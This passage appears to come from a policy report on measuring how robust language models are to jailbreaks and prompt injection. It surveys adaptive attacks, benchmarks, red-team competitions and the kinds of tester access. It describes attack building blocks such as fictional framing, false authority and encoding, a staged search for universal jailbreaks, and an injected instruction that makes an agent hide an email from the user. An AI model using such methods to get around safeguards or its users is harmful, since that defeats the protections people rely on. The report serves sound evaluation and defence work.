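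Later studies found the same kind of gap with smaller budgets. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues gave a language model only six rounds to improve each injection, and told it only how often each version had worked. They scored each injection across all the user requests that might encounter it, so the attacker gained little from repetition. Success against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28% when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% when it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen3 model. The success rate of the strongest attack on each defence, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *PIArena* (2026) also reports much higher success with adaptive attacks against nearly all its defences. The gap is well established,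 but its size depends on the model, the defence and the attacker's budget.

### Defences that have held up better

Most of the defences that adaptive attacks broke try to recognise an injection or get the model to ignore it. Other defences limit what the assistant can do. For example, if a user asks for a summary of some emails, software outside the model can block payments even if injected instructions cause the model to attempt one.

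Ma and colleagues tested four such systems. Three of them, CaMeL, Progent and ROPE, generally held up, and attack success against the fourth, DRIFT, rose only from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. The systems also held up on vague requests, such as asking the assistant to do everything on a to-do list, where the injection can pass as part of the job. Adaptive attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE never succeeded more than 11% of the time for any kind of request. Against the filter PIGuard, they succeeded on 54% of vague requests and 17% of fully specified ones, so a tester could make a filter look better by choosing precise requests.

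This protection can make the assistant less useful. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points, though some of the researchers behind ROPE also worked on this test.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) independently tested the defence Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. They used only one small open-weight model and one handwritten attack, and they say the result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat but does not prove it.

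*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output check written in ordinary program code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a rule that catches a known password is much easier to write than one that catches dangerous advice, so such checks offer more hope against prompt injection than against jailbreaks.

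### Hiding the attacks

NIST launched a blind testing programme called the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. Under the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations supply a task and a dataset that others cannot access. Developers can choose to submit their models, and NIST runs them on this sequestered data, as it does in its face recognition tests. NIST publishes the scores under each model's name, with measures of uncertainty. The outside organisations learn how leading models do on their task, and the developers get a comparison that nobody could have trained for.

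The programme does not yet test robustness. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results from a single model, and its growth depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

To add a robustness test, NIST would need people or programs to attack each model and adapt as they went, because even a hidden set of jailbreaks is static. The models would then face different attacks, so NIST would have to standardise the attackers' time, tools and knowledge instead of the data.

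Blind testing also requires trust, since either the tester holds the model or the developer sees the prompts. Trask and colleagues tried to avoid both by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. Before sending anything, the developer and the tester each get a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave and check that it matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted prompts. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave, which releases only the agreed results.

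In the first trial with a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never used on any model. The trial still required some trust in Google, because it ran on Google's cloud, the testers could not inspect all of Google's code, and a Google service verified the fingerprints. Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review rather than the extra computing.

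A tester can also publish a list of the kinds of attack in the test (a taxonomy) and withhold the attacks themselves. Developers then know what to defend against and readers know what the score covers, but neither can check whether the hidden attacks were good examples of each kind. Withholding the attacks may also protect less than it once did. Ma and colleagues' program can use a language model to write injections from a short description of an attack style, so a detailed taxonomy could help criminals almost as much as the attacks would.

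### Replacing the attacks

Testers can avoid reusing old attacks by asking people to find new ones each time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by AISI and several developers. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant injections against 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, before staff and computing costs. The organisers planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

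New attacks make it harder to compare rounds. If the success rate falls from 4% to 2%, the models may have improved, the scenarios may have been harder, or the best attackers may not have taken part. Testers could include the same open-weight model in every round. If success against that model also halved, the newer models probably had not improved. Comparisons within a round are also difficult because participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, though Gray Swan hid the models' names, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

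Paying attackers for a fixed amount of work makes the effort easier to compare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic paid attackers to test its filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness in the version protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, which let them get useful answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. This is among the best results for any jailbreak defence, and the filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

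But the previous version, which protected Claude Opus 4, had also survived this kind of test. Paid attackers made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Even a large number of attempts may produce too few successes to rank two good defences. In the previous version, 569,000 attempts found five serious weaknesses. At that rate, 198,000 attempts on the newer version would find about 1.7 on average, with a roughly even chance of finding one or none. The newer version may well be stronger, but the single weakness found in it is weak evidence of that.

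An adaptive test can also fail because the attack is too weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper about a defence against prompt injection, describes an automated attack that got no useful feedback from the defended model and so could not improve. The researchers did not count this as evidence that their defence was robust. A standard could require testers to show first that their attack works on an undefended version of the model, as Nasr and colleagues did. This would reveal a broken attack, but not one too weak for the defence.

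Testers would have to repeat all this work as models and attacks changed. Even ordinary benchmarks are expensive to repeat. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a set of nine benchmarks that cost $40,000 to run once on nine models, and an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models is growing by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Robustness testers could save money by running old attacks after every update and paying for adaptive attacks at set intervals, or sooner if the safeguards changed substantially or someone discovered a new kind of attack. Old attacks are still useful because a model that fails them is certainly vulnerable.

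### What should testers publish?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists transparency among the points the members agree on, because it lets others repeat a test and check its conclusions. Nasr and colleagues go further, arguing that keeping attack methods secret would be more dangerous than publishing them, because people would go on deploying defences that only appeared to work.

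The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for selective secrecy in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED. It wants testers to be as open as possible by default, but says that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". It proposes that testers give the public a general description of the test, trusted bodies such as government institutes more sensitive details, and developers the details they need to fix their models.

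The Canadian institute also recommends holding back part of any test set. It suspects this part would have to be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, but the exact size is still under debate. The network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), says keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of leaks into training data, but it does not cover red-team testing, so the members have no common rule yet for attack sets.

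Selective secrecy seems the better policy for working attacks, but the public still needs some way to check the tester. A second laboratory could rerun a random sample of the hidden attacks and publish whether it got the same results. Testers could also publish old attacks after a delay. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes something similar for ordinary benchmarks. Developers would submit a fixed version of their model, and the organisers would run every model in the same way on hidden tasks, then release the tasks. For jailbreaks, the delay should last at least until developers have had time to fix their hosted models. Publication is harder to justify if an attack still works on an open-weight model, because the developer cannot patch copies people have already downloaded.

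## What independent tests exist, and what have they found?

Several organisations other than the developers now publish robustness results for language models. Their methods range from an industry consortium sending fixed prompts to models it does not name to government experts spending hours trying to break a single system. The tests differ in their attacks, their requests and what they count as a success, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

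### How far scores fall under attack

In October 2025, the non-profit consortium MLCommons published version 0.5, a draft of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, with contributors from Google, Qualcomm, NVIDIA and several universities. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The testers first send a model 1,200 prompts about 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and weapons of mass destruction. An automated judge decides whether each answer is acceptable. A program then rewrites every prompt using known jailbreak techniques, such as role-play and translation, and the testers send the rewritten prompts to the same model. Each attack is a single message, fixed in advance. The main result is the resilience gap:

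resilience gap = acceptable answers to ordinary prompts (%) − acceptable answers under attack (%).

Across 39 models, the average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. MLCommons also converts each model's share into a grade, from Poor to Excellent. The attacks lowered the grades of 35 models, six of them by two grades, and no model earned a grade above Good under attack.

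A model can receive a grade of Good while giving unacceptable answers to up to 23.1% of prompts, according to MLCommons' official results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. MLCommons sets this limit at one and a half times the rate of a reference model, so choosing a weaker reference could raise other models' grades without any change in those models.

Readers also need the two scores behind the resilience gap, because a model that helped with every harmful request would have a gap of zero. Of the 12 kinds of harm, sexual content had the smallest gap, 6.4 points, but also the lowest score under attack, 52.9%. Models gave so many unacceptable answers to ordinary prompts in this category that the attacks made little difference.

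The judge's errors may account for part of the gap. When Goel and colleagues tested the judge on attacked prompts, it missed 17.1% of unacceptable answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. If it flagged acceptable answers to ordinary prompts just as often, a model that gave only acceptable answers would score about 70% on those prompts, yet the average score was 79.9%. The judge therefore probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts, and the extra false alarms under attack would look like a loss of resilience. Goel and colleagues say they would not accept this level of accuracy in version 1.0.

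The models' average scores also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes, because every technique counts equally. The two most effective techniques lowered scores a lot and the least effective hardly lowered them at all, so adding weak attacks would raise the averages.

### Results without names

All 39 models were open-weight, and MLCommons withheld their names, as its policy requires for benchmarks still in development. The judge was so inaccurate that naming models could have unfairly harmed some developers. Anonymity also let the testers work faster. They did not spend time making sure each model ran correctly in the benchmark, and they skipped any that failed.

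But anonymous results put no pressure on any particular developer. A buyer cannot avoid the six models that dropped two grades, and another laboratory cannot rerun the test to check their scores. Carmakers improved their designs after IIHS published ratings for named cars, and NIST does not allow anonymous entries in its one-to-many face recognition test. A developer can still run the AILuminate benchmark on its own model, and Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum gap for each kind of harm before release. However, that would be a first-party check, and outsiders would not know which models had failed.

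Withholding names makes sense for a trial, but this trial has lasted longer than MLCommons intended. It had planned to publish version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In February it released version 0.7, a taxonomy that puts each single-message attack into exactly one category based on how the attack works. Two laboratories could use the taxonomy to show that they had covered the same kinds of attack, but MLCommons said version 0.7 was not a benchmark release. In mid-2026 its overview of the benchmark still relied on the results for the 39 unnamed models.

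### A search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, names the models it tests. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched on July 29, 2026, ranks hosted models by how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues used the developers' APIs, so they tested the filters as well as the weights.

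The researchers started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, taken mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these, because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. Twenty-three are core strategies for presenting the harmful request, such as placing it inside a fictional story. Another 21 support a core strategy, for example by claiming false authority. Seventeen change the form of the request, for example by encoding it, and the other six are scripted follow-up messages.

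These blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. They also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 for each domain. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whoever asked, which outside experts reviewed. The other half stated a harmful purpose openly. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the testing had three stages:

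1. The testers tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, it went on to the next stage for that domain.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests in the domain, and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

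They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, 2026, and the other three models below in the week of July 13. The counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
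| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Random search therefore greatly understates how easily a skilled attacker could break a weak model. It may still be good enough for ranking, because the random and expert attacks succeeded most often against the same models and domains (a correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models). But both sets used the same building blocks, so a different kind of attack might produce a different ranking.

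FAR.AI also tested older versions and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Grok improved in biology, where the expert succeeded ten times against Grok 4.3 but never against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, there were about as many successes against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more.

Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models in the table. This may be partly because the judge tends to miss successes in biology, but the filters are probably another reason. When the testers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, each of the four services blocked at least 80% of them before the model began to answer. In the other domains, Anthropic's service still blocked every request, while Google's blocked almost none. Because all 360 requests were harmful, the test does not show how many harmless questions such filters would block.

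### Prices and a pass mark

FAR.AI gives several prices for breaking Grok 4.5. The $58 figure is the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced. The launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyberattacks alone. The technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak for cyberattacks. Each figure can be useful, but a standard would have to specify one. Otherwise, a developer and its critics could quote prices that differ almost ninefold.

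The launch statement also says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the technical report does not support this. The $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and none of the combinations was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

FAR.AI checked its judge more carefully than MLCommons did, but not independently. Five members of its own team, none of them specialists in the weapons concerned, labelled 600 responses. A second person also labelled 120 responses to check consistency, and the two sets of labels mostly matched (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). At first the judge agreed with the human labels on 86% of responses. The team then relabelled the 84 responses where the judge and the human labels disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. This raised agreement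 to 89% and lowered the share of successful jailbreaks that the judge missed from 28.5% to 23.6%. Because the team relabelled only the disagreements, the review could only improve the judge's measured accuracy.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The judge checked whether an answer gave specific, relevant instructions, but not whether they were correct. Expert reviewers did not fully agree on whether some of the chemistry and explosives requests were clearly harmful. The test also leaves out adaptive attacks, which would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

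FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. It requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that stop attackers from reliably using any known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques to get dangerous help. A model that fails lacks protection that other developers already provide, but FAR.AI stresses that meeting the standard doesn't mean a model is secure. The launch statement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

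Governments would need a more precise pass mark for that. Suppose one combination in 1,000 is a universal jailbreak for a model. A random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing them all, so the model could pass one test and fail the next without any change. Even if a sample of 1,000 contains none, the true rate could be close to 0.3%, or about 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million. A regulator could specify how many combinations to test and the rules for retesting. It would also need to define "reasonable", or a developer could object, as Chrysler did, that nobody had told it what the test required.

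Before publication, FAR.AI sent developers an unredacted report so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. None of the four models' developers seems to have replied publicly.

FAR.AI says it will update the leaderboard as new models come out, and it also publishes separate tests. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% of requests made with a short, reusable attack. This shows that a model can refuse almost every ordinary harmful request and still have almost no resistance to attack. The result can't be used to place Kimi in the leaderboard's ranking because the attack was different from the random search used in July.

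### Conversations instead of single messages

Cisco tested whether models that resist single messages also hold up in conversations. It sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits when buyers worry that models are easy to break. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five developers. Each model received 2,006 single messages and about 466 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could respond to the model's answers. These are some of the attack success rates:

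| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Conley and Chang conclude that a model's score on single messages does not reliably predict its score in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest success rate of the 15 models on single messages and the lowest in conversations.

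The increases are expected, since attackers can adapt during a conversation, but the decreases are strange. An attacker can always start a conversation with a single message known to work, so more turns should not make the same request harder to get through. The two tests probably used different requests. The single-message categories included profanity and specialised advice, while the conversation categories included murder and branded content. Some of the difference between the columns may come from the requests and not from the number of turns.

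The results for conversations are also less precise than the number of attacks suggests. The 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. Eight models had success rates between 8% and 16%, and chance could explain much of the differences among them.

The two results for Grok 4.1 Fast may be the most useful for a standard. Letting the model reason before it answered halved the attack success rate in conversations. Its weights were presumably the same in both cases, so a published score should state the settings as well as the model's name. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters or instructions that a company might add to its own product, so that product could do better.

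### Competitions and expert hours

MLCommons, FAR.AI and Cisco all tested jailbreaks. Gray Swan's public competition, described in a paper by Dziemian and colleagues, tested prompt injection. Employees of Gray Swan, the UK's AISI and its US counterpart at NIST, CAISI, co-wrote the paper, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the test.

The 41 scenarios covered assistants that use business and household software, write code or operate a computer. In one, the attacker tried to make the assistant mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

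Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a steady rate until the end, so the participants had not run out of ideas. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several developers' models, which suggests that the models share weaknesses.

The rules let attackers see the earlier conversation and know exactly which action to aim for, advantages they would not usually have. But attackers could not adjust an attack partway through a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues present the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real ones succeed. The organisers also turned off reasoning in most of the models, a setting that made a large difference in Cisco's test of Grok. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst even though its reasoning was on.

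Gray Swan's earlier competition for AI agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also covered malicious code and misinformation. Its later contests are closer to real products. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week contest, sponsored by the developer Reflection and others, in which people attack the kind of agent software that companies use.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes newer results. In a competition from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. Gray Swan also runs jailbreak benchmarks with private test items. For requests about biological weapons, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2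 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon.

AISI tests fewer systems in greater depth, and works with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report and fix the weaknesses it finds. According to Davies, by December 2025 its experts had found a jailbreak for every system they had tried to break. For developers' latest models, finding one took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the developer. Davies did not name the models, so buyers cannot use these times to choose one, just as they cannot use MLCommons's anonymous grades.

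Davies called the hours a rough measure. AISI's methods have also improved, so a new system that takes as long to break as an old one did may have considerably better safeguards.

Davies also reported that a measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, which suggests that greater intelligence alone won't make models much harder to jailbreak. He attributed most of the progress to developers' deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate filters and special training. That is encouraging for a standard, because a developer with a poor score can improve it.

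### Do the tests rank developers alike?

The tests broadly agree on how the main American developers compare. FAR.AI and Cisco both found models from Anthropic and OpenAI harder to break than Google's Gemini models and the Grok models. In the prompt injection competition, attacks succeeded least often against an Anthropic model and most often against a Google model. In Gray Swan's November results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also resisted attacks better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon in tests on both chemical and biological weapons.

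This is only modest evidence that the tests measure the same thing. If two tests ranked four developers at random, they would agree on the top two one time in six. FAR.AI and Cisco also tested no model versions in common, so they agree about developers, not particular models. The order of Gemini and Grok is less certain than the gap between them and the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cisco found Gemini 3 Pro harder to break in conversation than Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, but easier with reasoning on. FAR.AI tested later versions of both with reasoning at its highest setting and found Grok easier to break.

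Testers also seem to agree that open-weight models are easier to break. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tracker, and Davies has seen much less progress in protecting models whose weights an attacker can change. But some of the difference can come from how testers access the models. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that includes a test of common jailbreak techniques. Its testers reach closed models through the developers' own services, but run open-weight models locally without filters. This is a sensible way to test what a determined attacker could do, since the attacker can also leave out the filters. But a company that buys an open-weight model from a host with good filters would get a safer product than the index suggests.

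The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, which most of the tests above do not. A cautious model could therefore rank high with FAR.AI and lower with Artificial Analysis, and both rankings could be right. A model's rank could also differ between jailbreak and prompt injection tests, so a buyer should go by the test closest to the intended use.

Disagreement would be more worrying if two tests meant to measure the same thing ranked the same versions differently under the same settings. The cause could be chance, a poor judge or an unrepresentative set of attacks, and readers could not tell which ranking to trust. Testers could look for this problem by agreeing on two or three models to include in every test, and by repeating their own tests to see how much the ranking changes. Open-weight models would work best as the shared models because every laboratory could keep an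 identical copy.

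## How much can a tester learn without the weights?

A tester with an ordinary paid account can find out whether other people with such accounts can break a model, because the tester is using the same public service they would attack. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, defends such tests because their results reflect how the system behaves in practice and because deeper access carries more risk. But the paper presents these tests as the minimum for a useful audit, and a robustness standard may require information that a tester cannot get through a public account.

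Testers with black-box access see only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals, and white-box access gives them full use of the internals, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) adds "de facto white-box" access, which lets testers run any calculation on the model but not copy its weights, and "outside-the-box" access to documents such as design records and the developer's own test results.

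| Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Can people with ordinary accounts break the public service? | An ordinary account, and permission to attack |
| Does account monitoring catch attackers? | Ordinary accounts that the monitoring staff do not know about |
| Which layer stopped an attack? | The filters' decisions, or filters that the tester can switch off |
| How would the model behave if its filters failed? | A version with the filters off |
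| How harmful could a successful answer be? | A version without refusal training, for comparison |
| Do stronger attacks exist than the tester has found? | Anything that speeds up the search, such as filter scores, output probabilities or gradients |
| What could a thief do with the weights? | The ability to train the model further |

### What each kind of access adds

Suppose, with invented figures, that testers try 1,000 attacks on each of two hosted models, and ten succeed against each. Testers with only an ordinary account would give both models the same score. Testers who can switch off the filters repeat the test, and now 400 attacks succeed against the first model and 12 against the second. The first model relies heavily on its filters, so anyone who found a way around them would raise the success rate from 1% to 40%, compared with 1.2% for the second model.

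A tester learns more from a filter's score than from its decision. If a filter blocks anything it rates above 0.5, a tester who sees only refusals cannot distinguish an attack rated 0.51 from one rated 0.99. With the scores, the tester can see that the first attack is closer to passing and keep working on it.

Testers can compare a protected model with a version that has no refusal training, often called "helpful-only". When the protected model gives a vague answer to a dangerous question, they can check whether the unprotected version would have given a better one. Anthropic needed such a version to set the target for its paid attackers, who had to get answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

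Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers may show customers only a summary. The full text can help testers distinguish a refusal from a failure to understand the question, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. If a filter is a language model that reasons, its reasoning may also show testers why it let an attack through.

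Output probabilities make the search for attacks much faster. A model works out a probability for each possible next piece of text and then usually picks one partly at random. Suppose that a new jailbreak raises the chance that the model will begin to comply from 0.01% to 0.1%. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, and might abandon a promising idea. A tester who sees the probabilities could notice the tenfold improvement after one query with the jailbreak and one without. (A model that begins to comply may still stop, so the tester would have to check the full answers later.)

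Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Gradients measure how a small change to any of these numbers, or to the weights, would alter the output. An attacker who has gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to help instead of guessing. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, lets a tester see how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

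### Do white-box attacks find more?

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are stronger and more efficient, and that white-box audits find more problems even in systems that the public can use only as black boxes. Much of the clearest evidence in their review comes from image classifiers. Gradients are harder to use on language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. But gradient searches tend to produce unintelligible strings of text that a person would be very unlikely to think of, so testers who use only black-box methods may miss a whole class of failures.

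*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) directly compares attacks that change only a model's input with attacks that tamper with its activations or weights. The researchers used eight methods to make a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters "unlearn" hazardous biology. They saved copies at different stages of training and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with five input attacks and six tampering attacks.

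The original model answered 70% of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, representation rerouting, it answered 26% correctly, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised this only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning needed at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, which is probably too little to teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

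On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best input attack. The UK's AISI also supplied an input attack that it kept secret from the researchers who had built the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models. Che and colleagues conclude that testers can use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of how well undiscovered input attacks might work.

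The estimate may be too conservative for ranking hosted models. Under the best input attack, representation rerouting scored 28% and another method, RMU, scored 34% (lower is better). After tampering, the order reversed, with representation rerouting at 66% and RMU at 57%. Representation rerouting is therefore the better choice for a buyer whose users can only type prompts, while RMU is better for someone who expects the weights to leak.

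Milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on unrelated text, better predicted which models would be vulnerable to input attacks. When Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result from four attacks, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 using input attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering attacks included, a useful but not large gain. They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine models, all based on the same Llama model, and found no reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack, but nine models are too few to say whether one exists.

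Newer work does not show that white-box attacks always outperform black-box ones. In experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, stock templates broke models with less computation than a search using the weights. *Activation Surgery* (2026) describes a white-box attack that changes a model's activations but not the prompt. Its success rate on requests about cyberattacks rose from 39.8% to 69.1% when the researchers made up to three manual attempts per request. They did not compare it with black-box attacks, because papers define success differently and the number of attempts strongly affects the result.

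Seeing inside the safeguards may help a robustness test more than having gradients. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both government institutes several versions of its system, from unprotected to fully protected, along with filter scores and details of how the safeguards worked. The testers could first develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. They found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only patching the flaw. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and nobody ran the same test with less access for comparison. Still, companies do not usually restructure their safeguards over a trivial flaw, so the finding was probably significant.

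OpenAI gave AISI similar help with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including helpful-only versions and access to the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. None of the access described in these accounts required handing over the weights.

### Two scales of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they wrote for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon:

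| Level | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including helpful-only versions, full reasoning, and filters that the tester can switch off | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the tester's own data | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning, and the filters themselves | More than 20 working days |

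Each level also gives testers information. Even at AL1, they learn how the filters are built and how well they perform, which is far more than the university researchers in the earlier example knew.

Capability testers and robustness testers use this access differently. Someone measuring what a model knows about pathogens wants the safeguards removed, so a helpful-only version may be all they need. A robustness tester needs that version only for comparison, and must also test the product with every safeguard running. None of the three levels includes an ordinary account that the developer does not know belongs to a tester. A robustness version of the scale would have to add one, because it is the only realistic way to test monitoring.

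Brundage and colleagues grade something else, namely how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves. They call their grades AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What auditors get | Time and rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, with output scores and removable filters; limited company documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
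| AAL-2 | Grey-box access; staff interviews and internal safety documents | Months; $1 million or more | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Years; several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Also short-notice inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

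In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

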